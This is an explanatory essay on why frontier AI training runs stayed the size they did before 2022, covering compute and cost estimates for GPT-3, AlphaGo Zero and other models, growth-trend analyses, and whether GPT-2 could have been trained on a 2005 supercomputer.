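# What limited the scale of frontier AI training runs before 2022

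## Training runs and the things that can limit them

A frontier training run is one of the largest of its time, measured by the amount of arithmetic used to train a single AI model. The most famous one before 2022 produced GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 and which continues whatever text a user gives it. GPT-3 was cheap by the standards of the largest technology companies. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones 2020) cited an estimate of 5 million dollars for the computing and guessed at another 10 million for labour. By Jones's rough count, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about 20 billion dollars a year on research and development and another 20 billion on capital equipment such as data centres. Jones rounded the three companies' total to 100 billion a year, though the figures add up to 120 billion. GPT-3's computing cost was about 1/20,000 of even the lower total.

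Any of the three could have paid for GPT-3, or for something much larger, but none of them trained a model that large first. They may have lacked chips or engineers, been unwilling to spend the money, or had no good reason to think a bigger model would be worth having. Telling these explanations apart requires some vocabulary, a way to measure a run, and a fairly exact definition of what it means to limit a run.

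### What happens in a training run

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token in a text, which is a word or fragment of a word, from the tokens before it. GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer weighs the earlier tokens in a passage against one another to predict the next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, a computer runs the network over text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

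Nearly all of the computation in training is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, and much of it can run in parallel. An accelerator is a chip built for that kind of arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Training a large model takes many accelerators. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which came with 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. Storing them takes eleven of the larger V100s, and training needs more memory for its intermediate results.

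Developers therefore use clusters, in which a fast network joins many accelerators so that they can train one model together. When Microsoft announced in May 2020 the machine it had built for OpenAI, it described two ways to divide the work. Engineers can put different layers of the network on different machines, or they can give several copies of the model different batches of text and periodically average the copies. Both methods require the chips to exchange results throughout the run, and a chip does no calculations while it waits for the network. For this reason, as *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) points out, doubling the number of GPUs may not halve the training time.

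Waiting is one reason chips run below their peak speed in practice. Utilisation measures this gap, and *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines it as the model's observed operations per second divided by the combined peak speed of all the chips. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports 30 percent of peak on a single GPU, which it considers a strong baseline. Spreading the work over a cluster kept 76 percent of that speed per chip, or about 23 percent of peak. Such low figures are not limited to early software. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for the main phase of its training, on far newer chips.

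### Counting the operations

The standard measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one addition or multiplication). For a transformer there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where the 6 comes from. For each token, the forward pass, which makes the prediction, uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4 per parameter, because it computes derivatives for both the parameters and the network's intermediate values.

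The rule leaves out the step in which the network compares tokens with one another. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the ratio of omitted to counted computation in the forward pass is the passage length divided by twelve times the network's internal width. For GPT-3, with passages of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, that ratio is about 1.4 percent. The omission would matter more for longer passages or narrower networks.

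Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the model, gives 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Its figure is slightly lower because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations per second, so such a machine would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

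### From operations to days

The length of a training run is its total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. NVIDIA (2019) lists a peak of 125 trillion operations per second for the version of the V100 with the fastest links between chips. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion per chip for GPT-3, or about 20 percent utilisation. At that speed, the run takes 1.28 million seconds on 10,000 chips, a little under 15 days.

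| Utilisation of a V100 | One chip | 10,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (peak speed) | 80 years | 2.9 days |
| 20% (OpenAI's measurement) | about 400 years | 14.8 days |
| 10% | 800 years | 29 days |

Training time is easy to underestimate. *Carbontracker* (2020) divided GPT-3's training compute by a peak speed and got about 28,000 GPU-days. At the speed OpenAI measured, training would take about 148,000 GPU-days.

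The figure of 10,000 chips is the uncertain part of the calculation. Patterson and colleagues took it from an Nvidia press release and needed it only to fill in a table. They note that 20 weeks on 1,000 GPUs would have served their purpose equally well. Microsoft's machine did have 10,000 GPUs, but Brown and colleagues write that they used part of a cluster, so the real run probably lasted longer than two weeks. The total of 148,000 chip-days does not depend on the number of chips used. A laboratory with fewer chips can train for longer, up to a point, and newer chips shorten the run. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 1,024 of Nvidia's next model, the A100, would train a GPT-3 in 34 days.

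All of these figures cover the final training run only. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), which analyses more than 120 models, uses the same convention because researchers seldom report earlier experiments. Patterson and colleagues mention one project in which exploration used about as much computing as the final run, though that was a search for image models and may not be a good guide to GPT-3. Where a paper does not give enough detail to count operations, Epoch AI estimates compute from chip-time, often assuming 10 percent utilisation. For GPT-3 that assumption would have produced half the true figure. Published estimates of training compute for other models can easily be off by a factor of two, so smaller differences are not a reliable basis for comparing runs.

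### Five possible limits

*Hardware* means accelerator chips that an organisation can use together, along with the memory, fast network, building and power they need. Chips scattered over many small machines are of little use for training a large model, which requires them in one cluster.

*Capital* is the money to buy or rent that hardware and to pay the people who run it.

*Staff* means people who can get a cluster to train a single model. Brown and colleagues list seven people who built the large models and the software that trained them, and another six who tuned OpenAI's clusters. This work takes different skills from inventing a new network design, so a laboratory can have many excellent researchers and still have too few people who can do it.

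*Commitment* is an organisation's decision to give a large share of its chips, money and staff to one run. It is separate from capital because a large run displaces other work. While chips are training one very large model for a month, a hundred researchers cannot use them for their own experiments.

*Knowledge* includes both methods and evidence that larger runs are worthwhile. The methods cover how to split a model over thousands of chips, and which design and settings to use. As for the evidence, in January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, a pattern that held over several orders of magnitude. By their fitted formula, known as a scaling law, ten times the training compute lowers the error by about 11 percent. That was good evidence that a bigger model would predict text better. But an executive could not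 use it to judge whether the improvement was worth ten times the cost, because nobody had a formula relating prediction error to useful abilities.

Some informed people read the evidence as a case against further scaling. Brown and colleagues cite critics who compared two record-holding models and found that the larger, at twice the size, gained only 1.5 percent on a test that asks for the last word of a passage. The critics concluded that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". GPT-3 later beat the record on that test by 8 points without being given any worked examples, but getting that result required training GPT-3 first.

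### When a limit binds

Most organisations were short of several of these things at once, so a list of shortages explains little. *Diagnostics Before Prescription* describes a method from development economics that Rodrik developed with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco for countries with slow growth. Its premise is that some constraints limit growth more than others, so it makes sense to look for the most serious one. By the same reasoning, a limit on training runs is binding if relaxing it alone would have led to a larger run.

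The supply of text was finite, but it did not limit the size of GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages and trained on less than half of them, so having twice as much text would not have made the model any larger.

The definition is harder to apply because money takes time to turn into chips and people. Microsoft needed six months to design and deploy OpenAI's machine, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Says It’s Built a Top-Five Supercomputer in the Cloud for AI*, and that was much faster than usual because Microsoft could draw on an existing cloud business and its suppliers. A laboratory that receives 50 million dollars in January and wants to start training in February is limited by hardware. If it can wait a year, it was limited by capital, and the money has removed that limit. Any claim about a binding limit therefore needs a time horizon,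 and the natural one is the time it takes to prepare a run, from several months to a year or two. Money could buy the chips for a GPT-3 within that time, since Jones put them at about 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales for one quarter. It is less certain that money could buy the engineers. A rich laboratory can outbid a poorer one for someone who has trained a large model, but this does not increase the number of such people.

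The time horizon also determines what "no other" should mean. A wealthy firm might have neither a large cluster nor any belief in large models. If everything else stays fixed, changing just one of these doesn't lead to a large training run, because the firm needs both. Over a year, though, managers who came to believe in large models would order a cluster, while a cluster given to them without that belief would go to other projects. The binding limit is therefore knowledge and commitment, even though the firm also lacks the hardware.

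Easing one limit can sometimes also compensate for another. Engineers who raise utilisation from 20 to 40 percent have in effect doubled the cluster. In such a case both staff and hardware limit the run, and the most one can ask is whether a realistic increase in staff or in hardware would have made more difference.

Most of the disagreement is about rich firms that did not spend. In the comments under Jones's essay, the writer Gwern argued that OpenAI's competitors had all the computing budget they needed and lacked "the courage of their convictions". Other commenters thought Google might be right to hold back. One could not see what Google would use GPT-3 for, since it would cost much more to run than the company's existing text prediction and might add little. The same commenter thought it too early to scale up existing designs when better ones might turn up. Outsiders see a large budget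 and no run whether a firm lacks knowledge or commitment. Knowledge was the binding limit if good evidence would have persuaded the firm's managers to go ahead, and commitment was the limit if they already accepted that scale would be worth the money but still would not release the chips. The managers may also have understood the prospects correctly and had better uses for the money. In that case more commitment would still have produced a larger run, so commitment was the binding limit by the definition, but calling it a failure of nerve would be unfair.

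One reply in the thread argued that even a firm that gave the doubters a 30 percent chance of being right should bet a billion dollars on the other 70. The doubters disputed that 70 percent, which weakens the argument. Nine months later Jones described the essay as "shrill" and conceded that convincing the people who held the budgets was much harder than expected. This is some evidence that capital was not the limit at the largest firms, but it does not show whether conviction or evidence was missing. Answering that requires looking at what people inside the firms said at the time and how quickly they changed course once GPT-3 existed.

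A limit that binds one organisation may not affect another. Five million dollars was out of reach for most university groups, however convinced they were, and trivial for Google. Limits may also differ within a company. The commenter who doubted the use of GPT-3 also wondered how many people inside Google could approve spending 15 million dollars, and at least one of them would have had to believe in the market for it. If managers refuse to fund a run, the research team lacks capital, even though the company has the money and lacks only the commitment to spend it.

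## How large and how costly the biggest runs were, 2012 to 2021

In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in *AI and compute* that the training compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a more than tenfold increase each year. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov wrote on the forum LessWrong that this compute had doubled less than once since OpenAI's post appeared. This slowdown suggests that some limit took hold about two years before GPT-3.

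### Four estimates of growth

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems, from the 2012 image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs that Google's DeepMind published in late 2017. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They counted a network's operations where they knew enough about it. Otherwise they worked from the number of chips and how long they ran, usually assuming 33 percent utilisation. They used both methods for AlexNet and got 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error in a trend that spans a factor of 300,000.

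The choice of systems matters more. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that these data give the growth rate of only the best-resourced projects. The original transformer, introduced in 2017, appears in OpenAI's post as an example of modest computing. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of what AlphaGo Zero took.

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added later systems to OpenAI's chart, mostly using the same chip-time arithmetic. The compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Staying on OpenAI's trend line in April 2021 would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute. Lyzhov searched for larger runs and found none.

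Epoch AI's 2022 paper used a much bigger sample of 123 systems from 1952 onwards. Each had to advance the state of the art and also be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. The researchers fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute, repeating each fit on 1,000 random resamplings and multiplying every estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for error. Compute doubled about every 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022. From late 2015, the researchers also saw a group of 16 runs by large companies that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest. Compute in this group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 7.7 to 17.1. The researchers picked the group by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident that these runs are a separate category.

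By 2024 Epoch AI had three times as many estimates and a simpler rule, which counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The training compute of these models grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, but Epoch found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year.

| Estimate | Runs | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
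| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 large runs, 2012–2017 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | Largest run, 2018–2021 | under 1.3 | over 3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 98 systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 16 large-scale runs, 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release, 2018–2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |

OpenAI's figure was right for its period. In Epoch AI's 2022 paper, training compute doubled every 3.7 months across 31 systems from AlexNet to AlphaZero. The compute used in large-scale runs doubled every 3.0 months in those years and every 8.7 months from AlphaZero onwards, so extending the early rate into the 2020s would have overstated later growth. In its post, OpenAI called it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but also warned that cost would eventually limit it.

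Epoch AI's 2024 update found that the training compute of notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year from June 2017. Growth among the ten largest slowed to roughly fivefold a year around mid-2020 (90 percent interval April 2019 to December 2021), once the biggest of them had caught up with the biggest AI models of any kind. GPT-3 was a large jump for language models, but DeepMind had already trained a Go program with a similar amount of compute in 2017.

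### The two Go programs

Much of the disagreement about the trend after 2017 comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published that year. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies them as the first models above 10^23 FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. The next model of similar scale was Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020, and GPT-3 followed a few months later. OpenAI's chart ended just after AlphaGo Zero, which made growth look steep, while Lyzhov's comparison started from AlphaGo Zero, which made the following years look flat.

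Doubling times with and without the two programs are as follows.

| Runs | With both | Without both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record-setting runs, 2016–2022 (Epoch AI, 2022) | 8.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Ten largest at release, after 2018 (Epoch AI, 2024) | 7.0 months | 5.8 months |

The 2022 paper gives the first of these numbers as 8.5 months in its table but one year in its text. For record-setting runs before 2016, it gives 7.2 months. The slowdown in record-setting runs therefore almost disappears when the two Go programs are left out, but there are only seven records in the earlier period and nine in the later one. The 2024 update, which has more data, finds a slowdown from a faster earlier rate with or without the Go programs. In every resampling, a line with a bend fitted the data better than a straight line. A slowdown around 2018 is likely, but its exact date and size are uncertain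 because they depend on choices in the analysis.

The two programs show that by 2017 one company was willing to put more than 10^23 FLOP into a single game-playing project. They could reasonably be left out, because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which is unlike training one large network on text. Many chips can play separate games with little need to exchange results, so the programs don't show that the company's engineers could have trained a network of 175 billion parameters.

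Nobody knows AlphaGo Zero's training compute well enough to say whether GPT-3 exceeded it. OpenAI's estimate that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of GPT-3's total. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2.1 × 10^23. Epoch AI's researchers used roughly 3 × 10^23, and in their 2022 data AlphaGo Zero stayed just ahead of GPT-3 and kept the record until August 2021. Depending on the estimate, the record grew between October 2017 and May 2020 by anywhere from not at all to a factor of two, a range within the usual factor-of-two error.

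Estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, varied even more. A commenter under Lyzhov's post cited an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have kept AlphaStar roughly on OpenAI's trend. It assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. DeepMind's later paper describes 12 agents training for 44 days, and Lyzhov used those figures to calculate 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Robi Rahman then corrected this to 6 × 10^22, a fortieth of the highest estimate, because Lyzhov had confused single TPU chips with boards that hold several. The correction strengthens Lyzhov's argument, since it leaves no run in 2018 or 2019 close to AlphaGo Zero's size.

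By late 2021, the record for training compute had clearly risen. Training Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced that October, took around 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as GPT-3.

### What the runs cost

Spending on training grew more slowly than compute because each operation was getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimates a run's cost by dividing its training compute by the number of operations a dollar buys, assuming 35 percent utilisation and chips that are replaced after two years. Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, the cost of the final training run roughly tripled each year. For large-scale runs since 2015, it grew only about 1.6-fold a year, partly because AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were so expensive compared with later runs.

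*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) replaced that estimate with a more detailed one. It examined 41 models that ranked among the ten largest at release and found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.9.

Their method counts the cost of a run as the value its hardware loses during the run. It starts with the price of a chip, then adds the rest of the server (about 64 percent more on average) and the network between servers (another 23 percent). The hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year as better chips appear. In the case of GPT-3, a V100 cost about 11,500 dollars in 2018, or 24,000 with its share of the server and network. After a year and a half, that hardware was worth about 15,000 dollars and was losing about 4,700 dollars a year. GPT-3 took 148,000 chip-days,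 or 405 chip-years, so the run cost about 1.9 million dollars in lost hardware value.

Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity, which they estimated by multiplying the chips' rated power by the fraction they typically draw, an allowance for cooling and power distribution, and the industrial price of electricity. As a check, they also priced each run at cloud rental rates with the discount for a three-year commitment. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

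"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates the cost of the whole project, not just the final training run, for four models, including GPT-3. It assumes that each project, including experiments and failed attempts, used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run, with a median of 2.2. Staff costs are based on the number of contributors named in each model's paper, assuming that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project. Median pay, including equity, was 330,000 dollars a year. Staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy at most 6 percent. Hardware for the whole GPT-3 project cost 4 million dollars, which by these percentages implies a total of roughly 6 to 9 million. The pay data come from large technology companies and AI laboratories in general, so they may not reflect pay at OpenAI in its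 early years.

All of these figures are rough. Cottier and colleagues put the true cost of a run between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate for GPUs, and between 0.2 and 5 times for Google's TPUs, which Google does not sell. They had few reported costs to check their estimates against. Meta's log for OPT-175B, its 2022 copy of GPT-3, implies a cost of about 2 million dollars, while their hardware-and-energy method gave 0.7 million and their rental method gave 1.5 million.

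Published estimates of the computing cost of the largest runs before 2022 differ mainly in how they price a chip-hour. Epoch AI's 2023 study compares several of them.

| Run | Cost in million dollars | How the estimate prices computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.5 | Average GPU price for the year |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 35 | Hourly cloud rental |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.7 | Average GPU price for the year |
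| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.1 | Price of the V100 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 4.6 | Hourly cloud rental |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 2.1 | Average GPU price for the year |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | 3.0 | Price of the GPUs used |

Hourly rental prices include the cloud company's profit and no discount for long-term use, so estimates based on them are probably at least twice the developer's true cost. Estimates based on GPU prices are probably too low. The 2023 study's overall best guess is twice the figure based on the actual chip, with a range of 0.4 to 10 times that figure. For GPT-3, this gives about $2.2 million, with a range of $0.4 million to $11 million.

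AlphaGo Zero's cost is the hardest to estimate. In 2017 *Wired* reported DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying that its hardware had cost as much as 35 million dollars. This figure probably matches the rental estimate only by coincidence, because Hassabis seems to have meant the purchase price of chips that DeepMind could keep using. It also conflicts with OpenAI's belief in 2018 that the hardware for even the largest runs had cost less than 10 million dollars to buy. But any method that treats AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 alike makes AlphaGo Zero at least as expensive. DeepMind had therefore spent at least as much on computing for one project nearly three years before GPT-3, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for why it had not built a comparable language model.

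Cottier and colleagues found that buying the hardware for a training run costs 10 to 100 times as much as the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. A company that can use its chips for other work afterwards, or a laboratory that can rent them, avoids most of that expense. For a small laboratory with no cluster and nobody to rent from, the purchase price is the better measure of how much capital it would have needed.

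### Where the growth came from

Before 2018, most of the growth came from using more chips. In 2012 AlexNet's developers trained it on two GPUs for between five and six days. In 2016 Google researchers used 800 GPUs for 28 days to search automatically for good network designs. By OpenAI's chip-time method, the later run used about 5,400 times as much compute, with 400 times as many chips running for five times as long at 2.7 times the speed. This comparison slightly overstates the engineering progress, because the search trained 12,800 small networks and so did not need all its chips to work on one model. The number of chips then grew more slowly, rising about 20-fold in the eight years to 2024, when the largest well-documented cluster had 16,384 GPUs, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*.

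Epoch AI has broken down the growth of frontier training runs since 2018 into its components. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Utilisation may have contributed a further factor of 1.1, but only 22 models had usable figures. The samples include models from after 2021 because few earlier papers report the chips used and the training time.

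Estimating how much of the growth in compute came from more expensive clusters requires the price of computing rather than the speed of a chip. By Epoch AI's current figure, a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations each year as the year before. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, dividing out the effects of cheaper computing and longer runs leaves about twofold annual growth from more expensive clusters.

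| Source of growth since 2018 | Factor per year | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper computing | 1.35 | 21% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 30% |
| More expensive clusters | 2.03 | 49% |
| Total | 4.2 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Longer runs also cost more because they occupy the chips for more days. By this calculation, spending per run therefore rose about 3.1-fold a year and accounted for nearly four fifths of the growth.

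That is faster than the 2.4-fold growth that Cottier and colleagues measured directly. Their sample goes back to 2016 and includes many runs on TPUs, whose cost they had to guess. Without the TPU runs, their figure is about 3.0, close to the result here. The price trend may also understate how much cheaper training became, because it tracks calculations at 32-bit precision while developers were moving to faster, lower-precision arithmetic. If 2.4 is the right figure, spending still explains about 60 percent of the growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts compute growth since 2020 higher, at 4.8-fold a year, and also attributes about a third of it to longer runs.

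### Competing explanations for the slowdown

Spending on the largest runs rose throughout the period, and faster than the price of computing fell. It is much harder to tell from these data why spending did not rise even faster. Epoch AI's 2024 update suggests, without much confidence, that there was an overhang until about 2018, meaning that existing hardware would have allowed far larger runs than anyone attempted. On this account, developers who found that bigger networks worked better could grow their runs quickly by using more of the chips already on the market. Beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

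The 2022 paper lists other possible explanations for the slowdown. The global chip shortage, which began in 2020, may have delayed some later runs, but it came too late to have started the slowdown, which the 2024 update dates to between October 2016 and August 2019. Another is the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips, which often takes a dedicated engineering team. The paper also suggests that budgets had grown so large that companies hesitated to keep multiplying them. One outside estimate put the cloud computing cost of the whole project behind T5, a 2019 Google language model, at $10 million. Finally, companies may have trained large models without announcing them, in which case part of the slowdown is only a gap in the published record.

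In terms of the five limits, the candidates include hardware, staff and commitment, and the curves fit all of them about equally well.

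## Whether a model like GPT-2 could have been trained in 2005

Finding a computer that could have trained an important model years before anyone did is a better test than growth curves. In 2023 the blogger dynomight proposed BlueGene/L, which IBM built for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and which was the world's fastest computer from 2004 to 2008. Dynomight estimated that it could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days in late 2005. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019. It was the first large language model to impress the wider public.

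### The calculation

GPT-2's exact training compute is unknown, so dynomight collected four estimates. The usual rule based on parameters and tokens gives 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass through the text, but OpenAI made several. An unsourced claim about the chips used implies 8 × 10^20. The other two are both 2.5 × 10^21, but one of them is the figure for a DeepMind model of the same size trained on 14 times as much text, so it fits GPT-2 only if OpenAI made about 14 passes. Dynomight settled on 10^21, which corresponds to about five passes and is roughly 1/300 of GPT-3's total.

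TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), an edition of its twice-yearly supercomputer ranking, lists BlueGene/L at 280.6 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 10^21 operations would take about 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

That speed was measured on Linpack, a benchmark in which the computer solves a huge system of linear equations. Supercomputers run Linpack very efficiently. In June 2005, when BlueGene/L was half its later size, TOP500 recorded 136.8 trillion operations per second on Linpack against a theoretical peak of 183.5 trillion. That is 75 percent utilisation, while OpenAI reached about 20 percent for GPT-3. The full machine's peak was presumably about 367 trillion operations per second, which gives the following training times.

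| Speed of BlueGene/L | GPT-2 at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP | At 10^21 FLOP | At 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linpack result | 8 days | 41 days | 103 days |
| 20% of peak | 30 days | 158 days | 394 days |
| 10% of peak | 60 days | 315 days | 788 days |

Five months is a more realistic estimate than six weeks. Using the world's fastest computer for that long would have been physically possible, but an extraordinary request.

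BlueGene/L had enough memory to train GPT-2, but it would have been awkward to use. The largest system of equations in the June 2005 test had 1.28 million unknowns, and its coefficients fill 13 terabytes at eight bytes each. Training GPT-2 takes about 24 gigabytes before intermediate results, assuming four numbers of four bytes each for every parameter (its value, its latest correction and two running averages). But BlueGene/L's memory was spread over tens of thousands of processors, with about 200 megabytes for each. One copy of GPT-2 would have needed at least 120 processors, and perhaps 250 with room for intermediate results, so engineers would have had to split the model across processors, as OpenAI later did with GPT-3. The full machine had 131,072 processors, as eWeek reported, enough for about 500 copies at 250 processors each.

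The network looks like less of a problem. Suppose each copy of the model processes one passage of 1,024 tokens at a time, and then all the copies average their corrections. At 20 percent utilisation, a passage takes about a minute, and each processor then has about 23 megabytes of corrections to exchange, which is a light load even for 2005. Traffic inside each copy would have been heavier, but how much heavier depends on how engineers split the model across processors. The network would have had time to keep up because the processors were so slow. At peak, all 131,072 of them together matched about three of the V100 chips that OpenAI used for GPT-3.

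Part of the V100's speed advantage comes from using lower numerical precision. It runs fastest with 16-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for most of the arithmetic in training, whereas BlueGene/L's Linpack speed was measured with 64-bit numbers. The extra precision would have been of little use in training.

Price was a much greater obstacle. Dynomight puts the cost of BlueGene/L at 290 million dollars, which, spread over four years of use, comes to about 30 million dollars for five months. Cottier and colleagues' method gave 1.9 million dollars in lost hardware value for GPT-3. At that rate, 10^21 FLOP would have cost about 6,000 dollars, so the hardware for a GPT-2 existed in 2005 but cost roughly 5,000 times as much as it did later.

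### Why nobody would have asked for the machine

Dynomight accepts the two obvious explanations: nobody had invented large language models, and Livermore wanted its computer for work on nuclear weapons. But Dynomight thinks these leave open why nobody had invented the models and why nobody was building supercomputers for language.

To separate knowledge from hardware, dynomight imagines that civilisation collapses and people eventually rebuild the technology of 2005. They remember nothing about language models except that 10^21 FLOP and a lot of text are enough to make a program that writes usefully. Dynomight thinks these people would probably build one sooner than we did.

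In 1961 engineers knew the physics of reaching the moon, and politicians knew they wanted to get there, so the US government could justify an enormous investment in a distant goal. In 2000, by contrast, researchers did not know how to make language models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result would be. Progress therefore came in what dynomight calls "little hops". Cheaper computing let people run more experiments. Promising results attracted more researchers, who had more ideas and got better results, and these brought in money for more computing. On this account, falling computing prices mattered far more for speeding up this whole cycle than for saving money on any one run. Once someone has demonstrated a working model, everyone else can skip most of the cycle, because they know what they can get for their money.

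The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar conclusion much earlier, with a different argument. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching a human brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He put the largest supercomputers of the day within a factor of 100 of that speed and expected their successors to pass it in about a decade. But he did not expect anyone to use them for AI. They cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for physics problems that no other machine could handle, so he considered doing only what a person can do a poor use of them. He thought AI would have to wait until hardware that fast cost about 1,000 dollars, which he expected in the 2020s.

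According to Moravec, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. As computers got cheaper, AI researchers moved from machines costing millions of dollars to workstations costing about $10,000, so they had more computers but not faster ones. Computer chess was an exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines because a winning program brought millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Chess ratings also let everyone see that programs improved as computers got faster. Language models had no sponsor with a known reward to gain and no obvious measure of progress toward one.

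*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls a hope from the 1970s that a few billion dollars and an Apollo-sized effort could build the necessary computer in ten years, but no such project followed. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations per second, but roboticists could not use them. Virginia Tech had built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Training GPT-2 on it would have taken about three years at its benchmark speed, so a university without access to BlueGene/L could not have built an adequate substitute on a moderate budget.

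Of the five limits, dynomight's explanation is mainly about knowledge and Moravec's is about commitment. Moravec's prediction was right about access, since nobody gave AI researchers the top supercomputers before neural networks had worked well on cheaper hardware. It was less accurate about price, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that cost far more than 1,000 dollars. The expense made sense because developers can copy a trained model. Moravec foresaw this in the same 1998 article, which describes large factory computers that process training data once and pass the results to millions of small robots. That weakens the argument about wasting a supercomputer on one artificial human, because a laboratory director who believed in such a factory would have had a reason to give it a supercomputer.

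### Whether there was enough text

A commenter under dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have found the training data in 2005. GPT-2 was trained on text from about 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. Reddit only launched in 2005, so a project that year would have needed another way to pick out good pages.

Raw text was less of a problem, at least for Google. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens. That is almost seven times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, and about 100 times as many as the one-pass estimate implies for GPT-2. These were n-gram models, which count how often each short sequence of words occurs and predict the next word from the counts. The largest model stored 300 billion sequences.

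Counting needs very little arithmetic per word, and different machines can count different parts of the text and combine their totals, so Google did not need a supercomputer. Brants and colleagues also simplified the formula for sequences with few or no examples. Their version, Stupid Backoff, came close to the quality of the best method as the amount of text grew. So by 2007 a rich company was already training very large language models for a product that benefited from them, using the kind of model that suited its machines. But a short sequence of words carries little information about a long passage, so counting more text could not have produced a model like GPT-2.

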